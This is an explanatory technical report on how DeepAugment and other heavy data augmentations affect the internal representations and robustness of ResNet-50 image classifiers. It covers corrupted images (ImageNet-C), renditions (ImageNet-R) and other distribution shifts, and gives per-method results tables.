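# DeepAugment and other heavy data augmentation: effects on the internal representations of image classifiers under distribution shift

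## Image classifiers, their layers, and test images that differ from the training images

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled photographs, and their accuracy usually drops on images that look different from those photographs, such as noisier or blurrier ones, or paintings. Heavy data augmentation adds strongly distorted copies of the training images to the training set, which reduces this drop for some kinds of changed image but not for others. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which makes such copies by passing each image through a deliberately damaged image-to-image network. Following the evidence on how augmentation affects the numbers inside the classifier, layer by layer, requires some knowledge of how the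 layers work.

### From pixels to a label

Hendrycks and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ResNet-50, a fifty-layer residual network. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) described ResNet-50 and other residual networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation.

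ResNet-50 takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer is a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights (a filter) across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them at each position, and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives large sums at vertical edges with light on the left and dark on the right. The sums from one filter form a map, or channel. The first layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and moves them two pixels at a time, producing 64 maps of 112 by 112 values. Batch normalization then rescales the values, and a function called ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. A pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 window and shrinks the maps to 56 by 56.

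Sixteen residual blocks follow, each with three convolutions. If x is the input of a block and F(x) is what its convolutions compute, the output of the block is

y = F(x) + x

The added x bypasses the convolutions through a shortcut. Where the maps change size, a linear projection on the shortcut brings x to the right shape. Kaiming He and colleagues added the shortcuts because very deep networks trained badly without them. A plain 34-layer network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one, and a higher validation error (28.5% against 27.9%). With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's validation error was 25.0%. Shortcuts also affect layer measurements, because each block adds a correction to its input, so an early difference between two networks can carry through to later blocks.

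The blocks fall into four stages. A stage is a group of consecutive layers that work at the same spatial resolution. The last column of the table is the size of the map times the number of channels.

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Size of each map | Blocks | Channels | Values per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (conv2_x) | 56 × 56 | 3 | 256 | 802,816 |
| 2 (conv3_x) | 28 × 28 | 4 | 512 | 401,408 |
| 3 (conv4_x) | 14 × 14 | 6 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
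| 4 (conv5_x) | 7 × 7 | 3 | 2,048 | 100,352 |

After stage 4, average pooling replaces each 7 by 7 map with its mean, which leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole image. The final linear layer turns these into 1,000 weighted sums, one score per class. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. Because the final layer only computes weighted sums, the earlier layers have to produce numbers that such sums can separate into classes.

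### Activations, features and the representation matrix

An activation is a single number that a layer produces for a given image. A feature is the property of the image that an activation, or a combination of activations, responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle, a patch of fur, or a wheel. Researchers can read activations directly, but features are an interpretation that they have to test.

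A representation is all the activations that a layer produces for a set of images. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for methods that compare representations, writes it as a matrix with one row per input, and this report uses the same layout. For n images and a layer with p activations per image, the representation X has n rows and p columns. For example, ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations per image after average pooling, so X for 10,000 images is a 10,000 by 2,048 matrix.

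Researchers can build a matrix from a convolutional layer's activations by keeping every value at every position or by averaging each channel over its positions. For stage 1, the first method gives more than 800,000 columns and the second gives 256. Averaging makes the matrix manageable but discards where in the image the activation occurred. Two studies of the same stage can therefore analyze rather different matrices.

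When two networks process the same images, the rows of their matrices correspond but the columns do not, because training does not force the seventeenth channel of one network to respond to the same thing as the seventeenth channel of the other.

### Augmentation and distribution shift

Data augmentation artificially increases the number and variety of training images by altering them and keeping their labels. The images are altered either once in advance or each time an image is used in training. Kaiming He and colleagues rescaled each image at random, cut a random 224 by 224 crop from it or its mirror image, and varied the colours slightly. Nearly everyone who trains on ImageNet crops and flips the images, and "the baseline network" below is a network trained with only that much augmentation. Heavy augmentation alters the images more strongly.

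Training on transformed images is usually meant to make a classifier invariant to those transformations. In *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) describes this as the classifier giving a test image the same label after someone applies the training transformations to it. He adds that this holds only to some extent and that the choice of transformations matters. Training with random rotations of up to 10 degrees, for example, may not protect a network against larger ones. An invariant decision is also a weaker property than an invariant layer, because the label can stay the same while the activations in every stage change, as long as they change in directions to which the final layer gives little weight.

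Test accuracy is normally measured on held-out images from the same distribution as the training images, meaning that they come from the same sources and were gathered in the same way. A distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions. These shifts vary widely, and one distinction among them matters most for augmentation.

Some shifts, such as noise, fog on the lens or a painter's brushwork, change an image's texture and the statistics of neighbouring pixels but leave its subject the same. Other shifts change the place, the time or the viewpoint. To isolate these, Hendrycks and colleagues built two datasets with their own training sets. StreetView StoreFronts has training images of shops in the United States, Mexico and Canada from 2019, all from one camera system, and its test sets change the year, the camera or the country, one at a time. DeepFashion Remixed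 does the same with clothing, varying the size of the garment, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. The baseline network's error barely changed with an older camera but roughly doubled on shops in France, where the buildings and shopfronts look different. Distorting the pixels of a Canadian shop does not produce a French one, so augmentation of that kind is unlikely to help equally with both sorts of shift. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that robustness is not a single quantity. Most of the evidence about layers concerns changes of appearance, for which two test sets have become standard.

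### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R

ImageNet-C consists of the ImageNet validation images with synthetic damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, chose 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
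- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every image. Some corruptions, such as fog, vary from image to image even at the same severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test results would then overstate a network's robustness. They allowed other distortions in training, such as uniform noise, and supplied four extra corruptions for tuning. The rule matters for studying heavy augmentation because a network that handles fog after training on unrelated distortions may have learned something more general than how to handle fog.

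The score is relative to AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012, because some corruptions are simply harder than others. For one corruption, let E₁ to E₅ be the network's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ those of AlexNet. The corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

usually as a percentage. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Lower is better, and 100 means as bad as AlexNet.

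Corruption error divides a classifier's error rate by AlexNet's, so a classifier can score better on a corruption where it makes more mistakes. Averaged over the severities, AlexNet gets 88.6% of images wrong under Gaussian noise and 64.6% under elastic distortion. Hendrycks and Dietterich give a baseline ResNet-50 corruption errors of 80 and 85 on the two, which means it gets about 71% of the noisy images wrong (0.80 × 88.6) and about 55% of the elastic ones (0.85 × 64.6). Its score is better on noise only because AlexNet's error rate there is so high. A ten-point drop in mCE, the mean of these scores, therefore does not mean ten more correct images in every hundred.

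A network with a low mCE may just be more accurate in general, rather than good at resisting distortion. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative version, which first subtracts each network's error on clean (undistorted) images. ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% and AlexNet 43.5%, so for Gaussian noise the ratio becomes (71 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5), or about 104%. This means the noise raises ResNet-50's error slightly more than AlexNet's. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 came mostly from its better general accuracy.

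ImageNet-R tests a different change of appearance, using 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes in forms such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos and toys. ImageNet's annotators had been told to accept only photographs, so such images are largely absent from the training set. Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid crowd workers to pick out the true matches, and had graduate students check the result. They kept to 200 classes partly because some objects, such as radiators, rarely appear in art, and partly to avoid asking annotators to tell apart drawings of similar breeds, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. The score is a plain error rate, which they compare with the error rate on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

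Each image in ImageNet-C is a corrupted copy of a clean image, so researchers can run both through a network and measure how much the activations differ at each layer. A painting of a lighthouse in ImageNet-R has no matching photograph, so researchers can compare a class's renditions with its photographs only as groups, and the groups also differ in pose, background and composition.

### Equal accuracy, different features

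If a network trained with data augmentation scores better than its baseline on ImageNet-C, the score alone is not enough to explain the improvement. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, distinguishes functional similarity, which concerns outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns inner activations. Two networks can be similar in one of these ways without being similar in the other.

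Networks with nearly the same accuracy on clean images can still differ in their outputs on corrupted ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports results for 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with identical procedures except for the random seed. On clean images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On the most severe pixelation, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Under brightness changes, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The random seed can therefore account for some of the difference between one augmented network and one baseline, and for a fair amount of it on certain corruptions.

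Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different hidden representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyze this for a network with two linear layers, which computes W₂W₁x for an input x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden layer but not the output. For example, suppose the hidden layer represents one image as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), which are at a right angle. Multiplying the first activation by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten changes these vectors to (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are only about 11 degrees apart. A researcher looking at the hidden layer would now call the images near-duplicates, even though the network's outputs have not changed.

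Braun and colleagues also prove that, in these linear networks, robustness to input noise does not determine the hidden representation. A gain in robustness from augmentation therefore need not come with any particular change in the features. However, the solutions with the smallest possible weights all have the same hidden representation up to rotation and reflection, and robustness to noise in the weights also restricts the representation. Ordinary training penalizes large weights, so the representations in real networks are probably more constrained than robustness to input noise alone requires. Simulations by Braun and colleagues suggest that the main results carry over to nonlinear networks, but a ResNet-50 is much deeper than the two-layer linear networks in the proofs.

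Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, without augmentation. The networks in each pair started from the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the reverse order, and both then trained on the same mixture of all ten. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their representations still differed. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that equals 1 for a perfect match, averaged about 0.86 over two layers. The matched pairs also disagreed on about 3% of test images, so they had not learned the same function. The result shows that CKA can be below 1 for two networks with nearly equal accuracy, but it comes from one preprint on an easy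 dataset and doesn't establish how large such differences are on ImageNet.

Two networks could share every feature up to the last layer and differ in robustness only because their final linear layers weigh those features differently. Accuracy on ImageNet-C would not show whether the difference came from the features or from the final layer.

A study of heavy augmentation has to determine what changes in the network's representations, in which layers, and whether the change explains the gain in accuracy. Comparing an augmented network with its baseline can answer the first two questions. The third is much harder, because a feature that differs between the two networks may be a side effect of training on heavily altered images. Testing whether the feature contributes to the gain requires altering it and measuring whether accuracy on the shifted images changes.

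## How DeepAugment and other heavy augmentations make training images

Besides the classifier, DeepAugment requires an image-to-image network, which takes in one image and outputs another. Hendrycks and colleagues used two existing ones. EDSR is a super-resolution network, which turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. CAE is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. When either network works properly, its output looks much like its input. DeepAugment damages the network before using it, so the output usually shows the same object with altered colours, textures and edges.

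### DeepAugment step by step

The pseudocode that Hendrycks and colleagues published in the supplement to their paper comes down to five steps:

1. Load the original weights of EDSR or CAE.
2. Pick a random subset of weight distortions and apply them one after another. The listed distortions negate weights, set them to zero, or flip and transpose them.
3. Pass a training image through the damaged network. After each block of layers, distort the activations as well, using operations drawn afresh for this image. The listed operations negate a random part of the activations, flip them, or apply GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.
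4. Save the output as a new training image with the old label.
5. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.05, go back to step 1 before taking the next image. Otherwise keep the damaged weights and go back to step 3.

For example, negating a filter that responds to edges with light on the left and dark on the right makes it respond to the opposite edges. The later layers learned their weights with the original filter in place, so they now draw those edges wrongly. The damage passes through many layers with ReLU-like functions between them, so its effect also depends on the image, and the same damaged network can distort two photographs quite differently.

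The network uses each set of damaged weights for 20 images on average (1/0.05), but it uses about half the sets for 14 or fewer and roughly one in twenty for more than 60. A full pass over ImageNet uses about 64,000 sets. Each set starts from the original weights, so the damage does not build up. The activation distortions change with every image, so images that share a set of weights are still distorted differently.

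In his thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, DeepAugment co-developer Basart (2021) gives a nearly identical listing that includes dropout (setting random activations to zero) among the activation distortions. He adds that the team did not try image-to-image networks that change an image's geometry, such as NeRF, which can render a scene from a new viewpoint. DeepAugment as published therefore mostly changes an object's appearance rather than its position or the camera's viewpoint.

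Hendrycks and colleagues write that they did not choose the distortions carefully, and they describe the 0.05 as arbitrary. They claim that the object stays recognizable, but they support this with example images rather than a test of how often people can still name it. Some of the saved images may therefore have labels that no longer fit.

Hendrycks and colleagues also state that DeepAugment's distortions do not overlap with the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. The operations do differ, since DeepAugment changes weights and activations instead of applying a blur or fog filter to the pixels. But the resulting images may still look similar, because a damaged decoder can easily produce blurry or blocky output. Some of the gain on blur and pixelation could come from training images that happen to resemble those corruptions.

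### Two saved copies and an unknown training length

Hendrycks and colleagues fed the images to EDSR and CAE one at a time, because all the images in a batch would otherwise have received the same distortion. They could not do this while the classifier was training, so they distorted the whole dataset in advance and saved it. Such datasets are large; *ImageNet_CAE_preprocessed_part2* (2026), a file on the research archive Zenodo that contains part of such a dataset, takes up 31 gigabytes.

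EDSR and CAE each produce one distorted copy of ImageNet. The classifier trains on both copies and the clean images, so the training set grows from 1,281,167 to 3,843,501 images. The classifier gets the same two distorted versions of each photograph in every epoch (one pass over the training set).

The larger training set makes it harder to compare the DeepAugment network fairly with its baseline. The DeepAugment network makes three times as many weight updates if both train for the same number of epochs, and sees each clean photograph a third as often if both make the same number of updates. Hendrycks and colleagues report neither number in the paper or its supplement. The front page of the code repository, *ImageNet-R(endition) and DeepAugment (ICCV 2021)* by Hendrycks (2020), links to the trained weights but does not give a training length either.

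The two networks may therefore have had different amounts of training, which can change a network's layers even when the images stay the same. Comparing the released DeepAugment weights with an ordinary ResNet-50 measures the effect of the distortions together with any effect of longer training. A baseline trained on three identical copies of the clean images, with the same number of updates, would separate the two effects.

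### Noise2Net: distortion by an untrained network

EDSR and CAE learned from real images, and that knowledge might be what makes DeepAugment's distortions useful. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with Noise2Net, a variant whose image-to-image network has random weights and no training at all. It consists of four residual blocks in a row, each of which computes

Block(x) = x + ε · f(x)

Here x is the image, f is a small stack of random convolutions, and ε sets the strength of their effect. With ε at zero, the image would be unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues drew ε uniformly between 0.375 and 0.75, so every image keeps its original content but gains a random pattern that depends on that content. The convolutions follow the design of Res2Net, a residual network whose blocks process an image at several scales.

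Noise2Net generates images during training and doesn't save them. It draws new weights for every minibatch, the small group of images used for one update of the classifier. Once per epoch, it also draws new filter sizes and dilations (the gaps between the pixels a filter reads). The classifier can therefore get a different version of a photograph each time the photograph is used.

Noise2Net distorts each image in a minibatch differently in one pass through a random network, rather than distorting them all in the same way. It does this with grouped convolutions, which split the channels into groups and apply separate filters to each group. For example, Noise2Net stacks five colour images, with three channels each, into a single input of 15 channels. The first group of filters acts only on channels 1 to 3, which hold the first image, the second group only on channels 4 to 6, and so on. In the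 published pseudocode, however, all the images in a minibatch share the same ε.

Noise2Net did about as well on ImageNet-R as EDSR and CAE together (57.6% error against 57.8%). Recognizing renditions therefore apparently does not require what EDSR and CAE learned about real images, though a comparison of single training runs cannot rule out that it makes some difference.

Two other methods have names similar to DeepAugment's, but their results are not evidence about DeepAugment. Deep Augmentation applies dropout or principal component analysis (PCA) to the activations of a chosen layer inside the network being trained. It produces no new image, whereas DeepAugment distorts the activations of a separate network and gives the classifier an ordinary image file. Deep AutoAugment searches automatically for a good sequence of standard image operations, such as rotations and colour changes.

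### AugMix: mixed chains and a consistency loss

AugMix doesn't use a second network. Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AUGMIX*, built it from simple operations such as rotating, shifting, posterizing (reducing the number of tones) and solarizing (inverting the brightest pixels). They took these operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for good augmentations. They left out changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, because these might overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They also used no noise or blur.

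Applying many such operations in a row quickly makes an image unrecognizable. AugMix instead runs three short chains side by side, each with one to three random operations, and blends the results. If c₁(x), c₂(x) and c₃(x) are the outputs of the three chains for an image x, the new image is

x_augmix = m · x + (1 − m) · [w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x)]

AugMix draws the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, which add up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution that by default makes every such combination equally likely. It draws m from a Beta distribution, which by default is uniform between 0 and 1. If m is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original makes up 40% of the new image and the chains make up 30%, 18% and 12%. If one chain rotated the image, a faint tilted copy of the object appears over the upright one.

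The second part of AugMix is a change to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For every photograph, AugMix makes two altered versions and runs the classifier on all three images, which gives three sets of class probabilities: p₀ for the original, and p₁ and p₂ for the altered versions. With y as the correct label, the loss is

L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

L is the usual classification loss and λ sets the weight of the second term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compute the divergence, let M be the average of the three sets of probabilities:

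JS(p₀, p₁, p₂) = ⅓ (KL[p₀‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M])

KL[p‖M] is the sum over all classes of p · log(p/M), and it grows as p moves away from the average. JS is zero if the classifier gives the same probabilities for all three images. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier gives (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.6, 0.4) for both altered versions. The average is (0.7, 0.3) and JS is about 0.054. Training lowers JS by bringing the three predictions closer.

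AugMix's classification loss uses only the original image and its label. The altered images affect training only through the consistency loss, which pushes their predictions to agree with the original's, whereas DeepAugment's distorted images have their own labels and are used like any other training image. Because the consistency loss compares only final probabilities, showing that AugMix makes a middle layer more invariant requires measuring that layer.

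The mixed images and the consistency loss can each help alone. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the mixed images produced most of the improvement and the loss added less. A study of the layers of an "AugMix" network should therefore state whether the network was trained with the loss.

Training length is also a complication. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks with AugMix and AutoAugment for 180 epochs but don't report the number of epochs for the baseline. AugMix also runs the classifier on three images for every one used in ordinary training.

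### Stylized ImageNet and PRIME

Stylized ImageNet gives each photograph the surface of a painting. A style-transfer network encodes both pictures as feature maps, then shifts and rescales each map of the photograph until its mean and spread match those of the painting's map:

new map = s_p · (map − μ) / s + μ_p

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the photograph's map, and μ_p and s_p are the same statistics for the painting's map. A decoder turns the new maps back into an image. The cat keeps its outline and its place in the picture, but brushstrokes replace the fur. The painting is unrelated to the label, so its texture and colours don't help the classifier identify the cat.

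The strength of the stylization differs between studies. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the original method gave the photograph's content a weight of 0 and the style a weight of 1 in the style transfer. In their AugMix experiments, they set both weights to 0.5, which lowered mCE by 0.6 points, and trained on stylized and ordinary images together. Networks described as trained on Stylized ImageNet may therefore have had rather different training images, and some were trained without any ordinary photographs.

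Changing colours can also make a label wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues show an example where swapping the colour histogram of a bird picture changes the bird's class. The risk applies to any method that recolours images freely, including style transfer and DeepAugment, and is greatest for classes that differ mainly in colour.

PRIME, from Modas and colleagues, draws its changes from three families of mathematical transformations instead of a list of named operations. One family filters the image with random convolution weights, another warps it smoothly, and the third alters its colours by passing the pixel values through a random smooth curve. PRIME applies these changes in chains and blends the results with the original, much as AugMix does. Each family has its own settings for strength and smoothness, so researchers can, for example, weaken the warps without affecting the colour changes.

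The table compares the five methods. Its columns on what survives and what changes are based on how each method works, not on measurements of the images.

| Method | Source of the change | What mostly survives | What changes most | Versions of each photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | Damaged EDSR or CAE | Layout and large outlines | Colour, texture, fine edges | Two, saved in advance |
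| Noise2Net | Untrained random network | Layout, with the original visible beneath | Texture and neighbouring pixels | New each time |
| AugMix | Blended chains of simple operations | Much of the texture and colour | Position, sharpness of outlines, tones | New each time |
| Stylized ImageNet | Style transfer from a painting | Layout and large outlines | Texture and colour | Usually one, saved in advance |
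| PRIME | Random filters, warps and colour curves | Rough layout | Fine detail, exact shape, colour | New each time |

AugMix disturbs positions and outlines but leaves much of the local texture, while Stylized ImageNet replaces the texture and leaves the outlines. If both made a network more robust in the same way, they should have similar effects on its early layers, which respond to edges and texture. Because they change the images so differently, there is little reason to expect similar effects.

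### How heavy is heavy? Affinity and Diversity

Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation*, introduced two measures that make "heavy" more exact. Affinity measures how badly an augmentation disrupts a network that never trained on it. To compute it, researchers train a network on clean images, apply the augmentation once to every validation image, and divide two accuracies:

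Affinity = accuracy on the augmented images / accuracy on the clean images

An Affinity of 1 means the changes don't affect the network's accuracy. If accuracy falls from 76% to 38%, Affinity is 0.5. The measure depends on the network as well as the images, which Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues consider an advantage. In a toy problem with two classes of points, moving the points along the boundary between the classes shifted the data but left Affinity unchanged. Affinity changed only when the points moved towards or across the boundary.

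Diversity measures how hard the augmented images are to learn:

Diversity = final training loss with the augmentation / final training loss on clean images

A network can reach a very low loss on a fixed set of images by memorizing them. If the images keep changing in new ways, memorizing is harder and the final loss stays higher. Computing Diversity, which is based on this final loss, requires a full training run for each augmentation, though the loss after ten epochs predicted the final loss well.

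In these terms, a heavy augmentation is one with low Affinity. Nobody has set a threshold, so heaviness is a matter of degree. Heaviness also doesn't determine whether an augmentation is useful. On CIFAR-10, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that rotating half the images by 45 degrees and blanking out a quarter of each image both had an Affinity below 0.83, but each raised clean test accuracy by more than two percentage points over a network trained without augmentation.

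Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured more than 200 augmentations on CIFAR-10 with a small Wide ResNet, and more than 200 on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Neither Affinity nor Diversity predicted test accuracy well on its own. Among augmentations that scored similarly on one measure, those that scored higher on the other usually gave better accuracy. When the researchers compared augmentations in pairs, the more accurate one had higher Affinity, higher Diversity, or both in 99.1% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet.

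These percentages are less impressive than they look, because 75% of pairs would pass by chance if the two measures were unrelated to accuracy and to each other. A pair fails only when the more accurate augmentation is lower on both measures. If harder augmentations tend to have lower Affinity and higher Diversity, which seems likely, even more pairs would pass by chance. The accuracies are also for clean test images, so the results do not establish which augmentations help with corruptions or renditions.

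Another experiment by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues is directly relevant to DeepAugment's saved copies. They applied each augmentation only once, before training, and used the altered images in place of the originals. On CIFAR-10, this almost always gave lower accuracy than no augmentation, and random augmentations always did worse this way than when they varied during training. They concluded that augmentation helps by increasing the number of different images a network trains on.

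DeepAugment also fixes its distortions in advance, yet its clean accuracy was slightly better than the baseline's, probably because it keeps the clean images and adds two versions of each, which triples the number of different images. The finding still suggests that fresh distortions in every epoch might work better than two fixed ones. Noise2Net provides fresh distortions, but it also replaces EDSR and CAE with an untrained network, so comparing it with DeepAugment cannot isolate the effect of fresh distortions. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report DeepAugment's Affinity or Diversity.

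Strong Gaussian noise is a hard case for these definitions. It is certainly heavy, since the baseline ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76% on clean images to about 29% under ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, which gives an Affinity of about 0.38. But it is not diverse in the everyday sense, because it makes the same kind of change to every image by adding random values to the pixels.

Diversity as a ratio of losses could still be high for such noise, though this is inferred from the definition, not measured. The noise pattern is new each time, which prevents memorizing, and it hides part of the object, which raises the loss further. A high loss can thus come from either varied or unreadable images. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues recognize that, at the extreme, an augmentation chosen only to maximize training loss would erase the image. They also consider measuring Diversity by entropy, roughly the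 number of different versions an augmentation can produce, but noise can produce endless versions too.

The range of corruptions an augmentation helps with shows more clearly whether it is varied in the everyday sense. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor near 1, the model's corruption error fell from 80 to 51 on Gaussian noise but stayed at 66 on fog and 57 on brightness. DeepAugment lowered the error on all 15 corruptions.

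## What heavy augmentation gains on corrupted images and renditions

In 2020, a ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest error of any ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R. Larger networks trained on far more data have since done better, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. They still matter for studying the layers, because a change in the features would have to explain these gains. Every network in the table was trained only on ImageNet, and lower is better in every column.

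| Training | Error on clean ImageNet (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C | Error on photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, baseline | 23.9 | 76.7 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| + speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 | 8.1 | 62.1 |
| + style transfer | 25.4 | 69.3 | 8.9 | 58.5 |
| + AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| + DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 8.0 | 53.2 |
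| ResNet-152, baseline | 21.7 | 69.3 | 6.8 | 58.7 |

On renditions, AugMix alone lowers the error rate by 5.0 percentage points and DeepAugment alone by 6.1. Together they lower it by 10.7, which is nearly the sum. The two methods probably work in partly different ways, since combining them would add little if they corrected the same mistakes. The network trained with both still misclassifies more than half the renditions. Using a deeper network, ResNet-152, instead of augmentation helps about as much as either method alone.

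Plain error rates show the size of the gain more directly than mCE. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) report in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that the average error on ImageNet-C was 58.1% for a baseline ResNet-50, 49.2% with AugMix, 46.6% with DeepAugment and 41.0% with both. They trained the baseline five times and its error varied by only about 0.4 points, so DeepAugment's gain of 11.5 points is far too large to come from the choice of random seed. However, they used the released DeepAugment weights, so the gain also includes the effect of any extra training.

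### The gain on each corruption

The corruption errors below are again from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Corruption | Baseline | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 67 | 49 | 46 |
| Shot noise | 82 | 66 | 50 | 45 |
| Impulse noise | 83 | 68 | 47 | 44 |
| Defocus blur | 75 | 64 | 59 | 50 |
| Frosted glass | 89 | 79 | 73 | 64 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 59 | 65 | 50 |
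| Zoom blur | 80 | 64 | 76 | 61 |
| Snow | 78 | 69 | 64 | 58 |
| Frost | 75 | 68 | 60 | 57 |
| Fog | 66 | 65 | 58 | 54 |
| Brightness | 57 | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Contrast | 71 | 57 | 61 | 48 |
| Elastic distortion | 85 | 74 | 76 | 71 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 60 | 48 | 43 |
| JPEG compression | 77 | 66 | 67 | 61 |

DeepAugment helps most with noise and pixelation. It lowers corruption error from 83 to 47 on impulse noise, but only from 80 to 76 on zoom blur. The three kinds of noise make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for about 40% of DeepAugment's total improvement, so its average improvement would be smaller on a benchmark with fewer noise corruptions.

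AugMix does better than DeepAugment on motion blur, zoom blur and contrast, and slightly better on elastic distortion and JPEG compression. The combined network beats both methods on every corruption except brightness, where it is one point behind DeepAugment.

### EDSR, CAE and Noise2Net separately

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on the clean images plus the distorted copies from only one image-to-image network, to see how much each network contributes.

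| Source of the distorted images | mCE on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 76.7 | 63.9 |
| EDSR | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| CAE | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| EDSR and CAE | 60.4 | 57.8 |
| Noise2Net | not reported | 57.6 |
| All three | not reported | 56.0 |

EDSR helps more with corruptions and CAE more with renditions. Much of EDSR's advantage on ImageNet-C comes from pixelation, where its corruption error is 46 against 63 for CAE, and JPEG compression, where it is 67 against 78. Although CAE compresses images, training on its distorted output left the error on JPEG images one point above the baseline's.

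The EDSR result on ImageNet-R is uncertain because the published numbers are inconsistent. Hendrycks and colleagues report errors of 7.9% on photographs and 60.3% on renditions, a difference of 52.4 points, but they give the gap as 55.1. The 60.3% may be a misprint for 63.0%, which has the same digits in a different order and would produce a gap of 55.1. In that case EDSR alone would improve on the baseline by only 0.9 points, and nearly all of DeepAugment's gain on renditions would come from CAE.

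Adding Noise2Net to EDSR and CAE lowers the error by a further 1.8 points, so its random distortions provide a benefit beyond that of the other two networks. However, using both EDSR and CAE also makes the training set larger than using either alone, so the greater variety of distortions may not be the only reason that combining them helps.

### Blurry photographs, shopfronts and clothes

Synthetic blur may not represent real blur well. Hendrycks and colleagues checked this with Real Blurry Images, 1,000 photographs they found on Flickr by searching for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". The baseline network misclassified 58.7% of them, the AugMix network 54.4%, the DeepAugment network 54.2% and the combined network 51.7%.

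The methods that helped with synthetic blur also helped with real blur, but less. Averaged over ImageNet-C's four blurs, the combined network's error rate was 20 percentage points below the baseline's (45% against 65%). On the real photographs, the difference was 7 points. The real images also vary in subject and composition, and some of the baseline's mistakes on them may not be caused by blur.

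On StreetView StoreFronts, where the classifier has to name the type of business in a picture of a shop, DeepAugment raised the error on French shops from 56.7% to 59.1%. It also raised the error from 27.2% to 30.5% on test images from the same countries, year and camera as the training images, so the increase in France is part of a general loss of accuracy and not a particular weakness with foreign shops. DeepAugment may have damaged the lettering and colours that distinguish a pharmacy from a bank, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not test this. AugMix lowered the error slightly, to 55.4% on the French shops and 26.6% on the other test images.

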